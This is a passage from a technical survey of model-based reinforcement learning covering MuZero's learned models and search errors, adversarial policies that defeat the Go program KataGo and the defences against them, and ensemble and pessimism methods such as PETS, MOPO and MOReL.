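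PUCT applies the same penalty weight however reliable the scores are. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule that accounts for reliability. The rule first calculates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action scores than the current policy's average. It then shrinks the advantages towards zero using Smith and Winkler's formula, so that less reliable ones count for less. Finally, it chooses a policy that balances these reduced advantages against a penalty for moving away from the current policy.

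Oren and colleagues report that adding the rule to Gumbel AlphaZero improves overall performance in chess and 9-by-9 Go. Their derivation assumes that errors are independent and average zero, so the rule would not correct a network that overrates a whole family of positions unless the error estimates for those positions were also large.

### A model that only has to predict values

Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced MuZero, which does not use exact rules as AlphaZero does. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second, the dynamics model, takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts the policy prior and the value from any hidden state. Training follows recorded games for five steps at a time and adjusts all three networks together. It fits the predicted rewards to the recorded rewards,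 the values to the later results and the priors to the search's choices, but it does not require a hidden state to describe the board.

The theory behind this design is value equivalence, which Christopher Grimm and colleagues defined in 2020. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions v if, for every combination of the two, the average of

r + γ v(s′)

is the same in the model as in reality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that fewer models qualify as the sets grow, until only the true dynamics remain. A later version, proper value equivalence, requires the model to give the correct long-run value of every policy in the set, and this is the version closest to MuZero's training.

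A model can be value equivalent for one policy and badly wrong for another. Suppose a robot enters a corridor that leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, but the model always predicts the red one. Waiting gives a reward of 0.5 in either room, so the model predicts the value of waiting correctly. Opening the cupboard in the room gives a reward of 1 if the room is red and 0 if it is blue, so the average reward is 0.5, but the model predicts 1.

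Planning with a model is guaranteed to be optimal only if the model is accurate for every deterministic policy, but MuZero's training data come only from the policies it has followed.

MuZero still matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its Go searches remained as good as searches that used the exact rules when Schrittwieser and colleagues raised the thinking time from the 0.1 seconds used in training to 10 seconds. Across 57 Atari games, however, scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move and then fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model is less accurate in Atari. MuZero's value targets also depend more on the network in Atari than in board games, because they combine ten real rewards with the search's estimate of the rewards after that.

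### How accurate MuZero's model is

*What model does MuZero learn?* measured the errors of MuZero's model by comparing the total reward it predicted for a sequence of actions with the total those actions earned. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. Predictions one or two steps ahead were nearly exact. Errors grew over longer sequences even when the actions came from MuZero's current policy, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy whose rewards it predicted best.

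The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of four or eight actions by how likely MuZero was to choose it, and found larger errors for less likely sequences. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also very inaccurate about the better policies that the same agent learned later. A model can't help a search find a better policy if it doesn't predict a higher value for that policy.

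To see what the prior contributed, they replaced it with equal probabilities for all actions, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. Search with the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and did much worse on the pole task than the same search with the true dynamics. In a further test on the pole task, simulated sequences had smaller errors when the search used the prior, because the prior kept the search close to actions the model had learned about. Because these tests left out the value network, they probably understate how well the full program plans.

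*Demystifying MuZero Planning* examines how averaging affects errors in MuZero's predicted values. The study trained MuZero on five games and compared the values predicted after many simulated steps with the network's values for the real positions. In 9-by-9 Go, single predictions became less accurate with more simulated steps, but averages over 15 or 30 successive positions had much smaller errors because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference, apparently because the errors were mostly in the same direction.

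These averages come from the moves of recorded games, which stood in for a search tree. They also measure only the error that the dynamics model adds. If the value network overrates a position by the same amount from the real observation and from the dynamics model's predicted state, the comparison shows no error.

More simulations improved play in Go and in Gomoku, where the aim is to get five stones in a row, and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once searches reached thousands of simulations.

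MuZero's search can also continue past the end of a game, because it doesn't use the game's rules to tell when to stop. In Gomoku, larger trees contained more of these impossible positions. They did little harm, since the predicted values stayed close to the actual result for about ten steps after the game ended.

### How much search adds at decision time

MuZero can search during training and when it plays afterwards. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tests these uses separately on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 9-by-9 Go. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the full MuZero program scores 100.

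| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one step of lookahead, for training targets) | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Computing training targets | 68.5 |
| Both | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when real rewards can correct its errors. In a separate comparison on the seven tasks other than Go, search after training added 7.4 points. Using 625 simulations instead of the usual 10–50 lowered the median score by 4.7 points. Only Go and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum task, gained strongly from search after training.

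The search also depends heavily on its prior. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior, and then took the action with the highest value. Scores fell sharply, even when the search used the exact simulator and only the value function was learned. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, looking one step ahead at all five actions was much worse than following the prior without search. The researchers conclude that the value function makes larger errors after actions the agent seldom takes. A search that tries those actions as often as the others then selects the ones the value function overestimates.

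In a simplified Pac-Man game with new mazes, long searches lowered scores even with the exact simulator. Scores began to fall at 3,125 simulations with the simulator and at 125 with the learned model. MCTS used its prior in both cases, but the prior and the value function had been trained on other mazes.

### Positions that self-play does not reach

Averaging, the prior and training on real results all rely on the network being roughly right about the positions that matter. Self-play makes this likely only for positions the program tends to reach. In the tests of MuZero's model on five games, errors were generally larger on positions from the start of training than on recent ones. The current program would no longer reach those early positions.

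In a two-player game, the search also uses the prior to predict the opponent's replies. This works well against an opponent who plays like the program, as its self-play opponent always does. A different opponent may choose a reply with a very low prior probability, which the search may have visited rarely or not at all. The game can then reach positions where the value function has had little correction, and where staying close to the prior no longer keeps the search near positions like those seen in training. Researchers have trained opponents to steer games into such positions deliberately, and these opponents defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs.

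## Adversarial policies that defeat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019. It learns by self-play and searches with MCTS, much as AlphaZero does, and with enough search it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo but lost to amateurs. Researchers call such a program an adversarial policy and its fixed opponent the victim.

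### The rules that matter

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so the opponent needs four moves to capture it.

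A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Neighbouring groups without two eyes often end up in a capturing race, in which each side tries to fill the other's liberties first. If a black group has four liberties and a white group has five, with none in common, White wins the race even if Black moves first.

A player may also pass, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones cannot avoid capture and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go leave most such stones on the board and award points for an empty area only if it borders stones of one colour.

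### Training against one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with victim-play, in which it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learns only from its own turns, because the goal is to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. In self-play, by contrast, a program learns from both sides of its games.

The adversary also needs a different search, because ordinary MCTS uses a program's own network to predict the opponent's replies, and KataGo does not play like the adversary. In its simulations, adversarial MCTS samples KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network and selects the adversary's moves with PUCT, as AlphaZero does.

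Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins 95 per cent of the time if KataGo misses it and 5 per cent of the time if KataGo answers correctly. A search that assumes KataGo will answer correctly would score the trap at 0.05. If KataGo's network gives a 70 per cent probability to missing the trap, adversarial MCTS scores it at 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68.

This method models KataGo as if it never searched, so it underestimates KataGo's strength when it does search. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the adversary's tree. This models KataGo more accurately but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so it is impractical against a victim that searches a lot.

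The attack requires running KataGo's network on chosen positions, but not access to its weights. The adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early versions of KataGo, which are all public. They switched to stronger versions as the adversary started winning, and then increased the amount of search KataGo used.

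Timbers and colleagues (2022) independently developed a similar attack on a replica of AlphaZero. The attack won 90 per cent of games when the replica did not search and 65 per cent when the replica used 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica with 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional, and possibly superhuman.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. The adversary secured one corner and left stones scattered through areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. The adversary scored its corner, but KataGo got nothing for the empty areas that still contained the adversary's stones.

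This attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo's strongest network, which played without search. Training it took 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues count these games as losses for KataGo, noting that it had trained on the rules used and that they had switched off its optional features for passing as humans do. A human player might still object that KataGo had really won, since the adversary's scattered stones were hopeless. We learn little about search from this attack, though. Against KataGo with just 8 visits, the adversary won 15 per cent of games with its usual method and 88 per cent when it simulated KataGo's search in full.

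A simple patch stopped the attack by preventing KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside territory that is certain to stay its own. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, which was nearly as strong as the original in normal play.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, which exploited a different weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large closed loop of stones, usually around a group of the adversary's own stones. It then surrounds the loop from outside and fills the loop's liberties. KataGo fails to defend the loop in time and loses all of it, which decides the game.

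| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and giving it more visits did not help.

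Training this adversary took 2,223 V100 days, about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo and a large share for an attack. The adversary still loses to amateurs, so it is not a strong Go player in general. The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players improve.

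Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves, which these opponents often did not play.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, did much better after studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten several more programs with the same attack, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among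 those affected. The attack therefore doesn't depend on a memorized sequence of moves that confuses one network.

### How the error survives search

In games it loses to the cyclic attack, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the loop. In some games, it first swings wildly between winning and losing. The adversary's own estimates are less extreme and change more slowly.

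Wang and colleagues measured this error as −ln p, where p is the probability that KataGo, searching 4,096 visits per move, gave to the actual result. The error is 0.69 if KataGo gives itself a 50 per cent chance of winning, and 4.6 if it gives itself a 99 per cent chance and then loses. In games that the adversary won, the average error stayed high until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. It presumably fell that early because play continues for a while after the capture.

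KataGo's search probably fails here because it scores leaves with the same network that overestimates the loop's safety. Suppose 1,000 simulations go through a move that leaves the loop in danger. In 990 of them, the loop is still on the board at the leaf, and the network scores the position at 0.99. The other ten reach the capture and score 0.01. The average is still 0.98 because nearly all the errors are in the same direction. The policy prior may also give little weight to the moves that would save the loop, since the network evaluates it as safe.

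Once the search has found the capture, it directs more simulations there on the opponent's turns, and the average falls. With more search, KataGo is more likely to find the capture while there is still time to respond. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately with more visits. The adversary's win rate also fell, from 100 per cent without search to 72 per cent at ten million visits. The two largest settings were tested with only 50 games each, so the difference between their win rates of 82 and 72 per cent could be chance, but the fall from 97.3 per cent is too large to be chance.

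The cyclic attack is poor evidence that a program's own search amplifies its errors, because the adversary won less often as KataGo searched more. The adversary's training found the error, using thousands of days of computing to look for positions that KataGo misplays. KataGo's search reduced the damage but could not remove it, because the search relied on the faulty value function.

KataGo chooses the moves that build the loop partly because it overrates the resulting positions. This is a form of selection bias, but KataGo's network makes the same mistake without search. Evidence that search amplifies the mistake would be positions where the network alone plays the right move and search replaces it with a losing one.

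### Why loops mislead the network

Wu proposed an explanation in a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. He believes that a network can learn, roughly, to start anywhere in a group, follow its stones in every direction, and add up the liberties and eyes until the group ends. A large loop has no end, so the count goes round again and includes the same liberties more than once.

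If KataGo's loop is the group with four liberties in the earlier capturing race, and the adversary's group inside it is the one with five, KataGo is losing the race. But if its network counts the loop's liberties twice, the count is eight against five, so the loop looks safe and KataGo plays elsewhere.

According to Wu, the faulty rule works on more than 99.9 per cent of positions from natural games. Large loops are rare and many survive anyway, so training does little to make the network learn a more complicated rule. Wu had also tested the ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero networks some years earlier and found that they had great trouble with loops.

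Wu presents this as his best understanding and calls it an oversimplification. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He also gives an example where loops break a different rule. An eye is usually worthless if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, but a group in a loop can survive with two such eyes, a shape players call a two-headed dragon. Applying the usual rule would underrate this group, whereas counting liberties twice would overrate a group. In both cases, a rule learned from ordinary groups fails on a loop.

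KataGo's internal activity is consistent with Wu's account but does not confirm it. Wang and colleagues compared this activity on two positions that differed by one stone, so that a loop was complete in one and open in the other. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Later training on cyclic positions changed the same channels. These channels therefore seem to affect how KataGo judges loops, but the experiment does not show whether they count liberties.

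Another possible cause was the type of network. KataGo and the other affected programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so following a group from stone to stone seems a natural rule for them to learn. A transformer can compare distant points directly, so it might avoid the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images. The program reached professional level, and with 32,768 visits it was just short of superhuman by the estimate on the project's website, but the original cyclic attack still worked against it.

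The weakness can therefore arise without convolution. This fits the training-data part of Wu's explanation, since the transformer also learned from self-play games in which large loops were presumably rare. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play contributes, since the opponent shares the program's blind spots.

KataGo added its own support for transformer networks in 2026. These networks may well play better, but the earlier result gives little reason to expect that changing the architecture alone will fix the problem with loops.

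### Defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days against the improved KataGo, and it started winning again with a slightly different cyclic attack.

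Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later versions, which had trained on more such positions. They also built a stronger defence over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In KataGo's training, 18 per cent of games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.

The table shows how new or retrained adversaries did against each defended version.

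| Defended version | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
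| After nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a loop. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one stone back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, makes that recapture illegal, so one of the adversary's dead groups becomes alive. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids. The attack became much less effective when KataGo searched more.

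Attacking took less computing than defending. The gift adversary used 6 per cent as much computing as its victim. Tseng and colleagues report that, for the cyclic attacks on KataGo's official networks, retraining raised the adversary's win rate from 0 to as much as 92 per cent and used 8 per cent as much computing as the defence. The ninth adversary used 26 per cent as much computing as the version it attacked, while the separately trained one used less than 5 per cent.

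Over the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it had met, winning more than 95 per cent of games with 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100 per cent. The cyclic attacks differed in the size and position of the loop and in the shape of the group inside it. These differences are minor to a human, and the same defence works against all the attacks. KataGo's network seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of loop without learning what they have in common.

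The defences still made attacks harder. The ninth adversary won fewer than half its games against a defended KataGo using 65,536 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 72 per cent against an undefended KataGo using ten million visits. Raising KataGo's visits from 256 to 1,024 also slightly more than quadrupled the computing that the separately trained adversary needed, largely because its training games took more computing. Wang and colleagues think that far more adversarial training might make KataGo require too much computing to exploit. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents to address the lack of diversity in self-play.

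In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because a loop, its liberties, its eyes and the surrounding groups can combine in too many ways for added examples to cover. The win rates in the table may not apply to current versions of KataGo, because the networks have changed since Tseng and colleagues tested them. In April 2026, the project announced a new, very strong large network on its training site and then began using it for self-play.

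### Human wins in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start in each game (강, 2026, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*). He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

Shin reportedly won these games without using the cyclic attack. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), describes the second game as a defence of his early lead. He chose an opening that quickly settled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He then survived a difficult middle game and played the endgame accurately. The newspaper values the two-stone head start at about 17 points, so KataGo gained roughly 12 points over the game but still lost. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

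PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, overlooking Pelrine's wins. Shin played strong, conventional Go and needed a head start, whereas Pelrine could win by exploiting a specific error even when KataGo had a nine-stone head start.

Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that humans can now beat the best Go programs by finding a bug rather than through superior strength. The Chinese portal 网易 quoted his remarks in *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！靠的不是硬实力是强行扮弱智 装傻欺骗AI* (2026). He said that players pretend to play badly and the program ends up losing its stones. He credited Shibano Ryunosuke, a Japanese professional and programmer, with beating programs that had a nine-stone head start, and said that the Chinese professional Jiang Weijie had shown him a crushing win over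 a top program. Ke did not describe the positions, so these wins may have used the cyclic attack or some other weakness.

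## Ensembles and pessimism

KataGo's network can output a 99 per cent chance of winning for a position it has misjudged, and that number does not show that the position is unlike its training games. A planner could avoid many such errors if it also had an estimate of how reliable each prediction is. Researchers usually get this estimate by training several networks on the same task, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their predictions differ. Pessimism means lowering the scores of plans that depend on uncertain predictions.

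### What disagreement measures

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Suppose a robot pushes a cube across an uneven floor, and the cube slides 8 or 12 centimetres with equal probability. Recording a thousand more pushes would not make the next one predictable. But if the recordings contain no pushes from the left, the model's prediction for such a push is a guess, and a few new recordings would improve it.

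Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that leads to model exploitation. A model that has learned the right probabilities for 8 and 12 centimetres gives the correct average reward, however random the floor is, but a model's prediction for an unfamiliar push may be far too favourable.

In an ensemble, each network can predict an average next state and a variance around it. The variance represents randomness, and the differences between the networks' averages represent lack of data. Where recordings are plentiful, every network fits them, so the predictions agree. Elsewhere, a network's prediction depends on its random initial weights and the order of its training data. Chua and colleagues made their networks differ further by bootstrapping, which means training each network on its own dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the recordings. Each dataset then lacks about 37 per cent of the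 recorded transitions.

These differences make exploitation harder. Suppose each of five models wrongly predicts success for one bad plan in 1,000, independently of the others. A planner that compares 9,000 bad plans in a single model will almost certainly find one that seems to succeed. That plan usually fails in the ensemble's other four models, so its average predicted success rate is 20 per cent, and any plan that works half the time ranks above it. The chance that a given bad plan succeeds in all five models is one in a million billion.

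### PETS and ME-TRPO

Two algorithms from 2018 established ensembles as a defence against model exploitation. PETS, by Chua and colleagues, trains five networks and plans with the cross-entropy method. To score a plan, it starts 20 copies of the current state and moves each copy through the plan, drawing every next state from the prediction of a randomly assigned network. The plan's score is the average reward over the 20 copies. PETS replans after every action.

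On four simulated control tasks, PETS needed fewer than 100 trials to match the final performance of PPO, a leading algorithm that learns without a dynamics model. On one of these tasks, making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run, PETS used 125 times less data than PPO and 8 times less than SAC, which also learns without a dynamics model.

The ensemble was only part of the reason. Chua and colleagues also tested a single network that predicted variances and an ensemble that did not. Both did worse than the full method on every task but the simplest, and the single network with variances did better overall than the ensemble without them. A single network without variances did worst.

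The other algorithm, ME-TRPO, uses an ensemble to train a policy before the agent acts. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues point out in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) that testing a model on held-out recordings does not prevent a policy from exploiting the model's errors, because policy training leads to states that the recordings barely cover. When they used a single model on a swimming task, the predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell.

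ME-TRPO picks a random member of the ensemble to predict each simulated step, so the policy cannot rely on the errors of any one model. Every few updates, it tests the policy in each model separately. If the policy has improved in fewer than 70 per cent of them, training soon stops and the agent collects new data. ME-TRPO matched model-free algorithms with about 100 times less data, and its results improved as the ensemble grew from 5 to 20 models.

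Performance also depended on how the algorithm combined the predictions. When Kurutach and colleagues used the average or median of the predicted next states, the half-cheetah's performance fell late in training, probably because the average of several models is itself a single fixed model that a policy can learn to exploit.

### MOPO and the price of uncertainty

PETS and ME-TRPO collect new data as they learn, so they can correct a model after a plan fails. An algorithm that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, cannot. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore subtract a penalty from every predicted reward:

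penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets how much that error counts. Suppose a robot can choose between two plans, and four models predict the return of each plan. For simplicity, the penalty applies once to each whole plan, and u is the standard deviation of that plan's four predicted returns.

| Plan | Predicted returns | Average | u | Score at λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
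|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar | 5, 5, 13, 13 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The familiar plan ranks first only when λ exceeds 1. If the familiar plan is really worth 6 and the unfamiliar one 5, choosing the familiar plan gains 1. If the unfamiliar plan is really worth 13, the same choice loses 7. The models' disagreement shows that the prediction is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low.

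Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's penalized return in the model is never higher than its true return. The true return of MOPO's learned policy is therefore at least that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the total uncertainty π encounters in the model. The policy that collected the data should encounter little uncertainty, so MOPO should do about as well as that policy or better.

The proof assumes that u is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. It also requires a large λ. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the proof's mildest assumption about the value function gives λ = 99, so an error estimate of 0.01 cancels almost all of the reward for a step.

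In practice, nobody has such an error estimate, so Yu and colleagues chose λ by hand and set u to the largest standard deviation that any member of the ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this measure has no theoretical guarantee. It also doesn't measure how much the members disagree, although the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MOPO-style penalties that way. If the members predicted very different next states, each with a small standard deviation, the penalty would still be small. Chua and colleagues had already warned that predicted variances can take arbitrary values far from the training data.

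### MOReL's halting state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four models and measures their disagreement as the largest distance between any two of their predicted next states. If this distance exceeds a threshold, MOReL treats the action as unknown and sends the simulated agent to a halting state, where it receives a low reward for the rest of the episode. The agent therefore learns to stay where the models agree. MOPO's penalty is more lenient because it lets an agent take a few uncertain steps if they lead to enough reward.

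MOReL's guarantee assumes that the model's error is below a given limit for every action marked as known. A policy's true return then cannot be much lower than its return in the pessimistic model. How far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy depends mainly on how soon the best policy takes an action not marked as known. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this part of the bound is 73 if the best policy first does so after 100 steps, and 1.3 if it does so after 500.

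The table gives results for three simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Expert mix" data come partly from a fully trained agent, and "training history" data come from an agent that was still learning. The first column is for MBPO, which MOPO builds on and which uses an ensemble without a penalty. The last column is for a policy that imitates the recorded actions.

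| Robot and data | Ensemble, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, expert mix | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 35.8 |
| Walker, expert mix | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 | 6.4 |
| Hopper, expert mix | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 | 111.9 |
| Hopper, training history | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 | 11.8 |

Adding the penalty raised the average score on 11 of the 12 datasets that Yu and colleagues tested. The exception was the hopper with expert data, where the penalty more than halved the score. MOReL averaged 64 over the 12 datasets, and MOPO averaged 37. But the two also train their policies differently, so the halting state may not account for the whole gap.

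Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in a learned model without the halting state. On three of four robots, real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates, whereas with the halting state it rose almost steadily. The return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real return.

A pessimistic agent can still learn behaviour that it has not seen. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah running and changed the reward so that the half-cheetah also had to jump. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO's policy scored 4,017 and the version without a penalty scored 2,971.

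### Uncertainty inside a search tree

Ordinary MCTS has no place for such estimates. Its values converge on the best return available in the learned model, which may be a poor guide to the real environment. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, attach an uncertainty to each leaf's value and to each predicted reward, and pass these up the tree with the scores. For each step of a simulation, the backup is

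variance of return = variance of reward + γ² × variance of return from the next state

The search then averages the standard deviations of all simulations through an action to get that action's uncertainty, σ(a). If two simulations have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4, σ(a) is 0.3. If their errors were independent, they would partly cancel and σ(a) would be 0.22. Oren and colleagues use the larger figure because the same network made both predictions.

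When choosing which action to simulate, the search replaces the average score Q(a) with Q(a) + β σ(a), where σ(a) measures uncertainty. The search favors uncertain actions if β is positive and penalizes them if β is negative.

| Action | Q | σ | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

A positive β suits an agent that is still learning. If the unfamiliar action turns out badly, the agent loses one episode but gains data to correct its estimate. Once the agent must perform well or can no longer learn, a failure is just as bad but doesn't bring that benefit, so a negative β makes more sense. Too much caution during learning can be harmful even when it prevents the agent from exploiting model errors. Kurutach and colleagues found that stopping policy training according to the policy's real performance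 worked less well than the 70 per cent rule, because the agent explored too little to train a good model.

Oren and colleagues tested only the optimistic version. In Deep Sea, an agent crosses a grid where only one path leads to the main reward and each step along that path brings a small penalty. AlphaZero with ordinary MCTS almost never solved it, while the new search solved grids of up to 50 by 50. A MuZero agent that used uncertainty to choose actions, but not inside its search, solved a 40-by-40 grid in only two of five runs. In a second test, the new search also needed far fewer attempts than AlphaZero to write a correct program in a language with only one instruction.

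For acting with a fixed dataset, they propose a negative β but give no results. With a learned dynamics model, the states deep in the tree may also be wrong, so uncertainty should accumulate with depth as well. Oren and colleagues suggest a way to do this, but their MuZero experiments did not use it.

### Newer methods

MOPO and MOReL remain the standard examples of pessimistic planning with a learned model, and recent methods adapt them. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to real robots, using epistemic uncertainty to compute it. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulation when it reaches an unreliable region. This is equivalent to entering a MOReL-style halting state with a reward of zero, which deters an agent only if continuing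 would earn more than zero.

Pessimism can also apply to the value function, as in TD3's minimum of two critics. In Dream-MPC, Spieler and Behnke calculate u at every step by multiplying the average of several critics' estimates by their standard deviation, with λ = 0.01. If the estimates average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the penalty λu is 10. Multiplying by the average allows the same λ to be used for tasks with very different returns. But if the average were negative, the formula would reward uncertainty, so it suits tasks with positive returns.

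A penalty on every step can make a planner too cautious even where the model is good. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, argue for using the model freely where it is reliable and not at all elsewhere. Their method, Infoprop, stops a simulation when the epistemic uncertainty of a single step exceeds one limit or the uncertainty accumulated since the start exceeds another. The second limit stops simulations in which every step looks safe but small errors add up.

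Infoprop also draws the next state differently from PETS, which can pick a random ensemble member at each step. Picking at random adds the members' disagreements to the simulated randomness, so the simulation becomes more random than the real world. Infoprop combines the members' predictions into one estimate and removes most of this extra noise, which allows much longer simulations.

With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional planning controller. In a related method, the agent learns a safety filter that replaces actions likely to lead to failure or to states where the model is uncertain. Frauenknecht and colleagues report about a hundred times fewer failures than methods that only limit the expected number of failures, though the filter gives no strict guarantee. As the agent collects data, the region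 where the model is reliable grows and the filter becomes less restrictive.

### Errors that all members share

Infoprop assumes that the ensemble's errors average out within the region it treats as reliable. This fails if all the members make the same mistake, which is likely when they learn from the same data. In the Wall task tested by Tian and colleagues, the recorded positions showed only half of each movement, so any number of models trained on those recordings would agree on the wrong distance. Separate training does not ensure independence either, since several Go programs trained by different teams all misjudge large loops.

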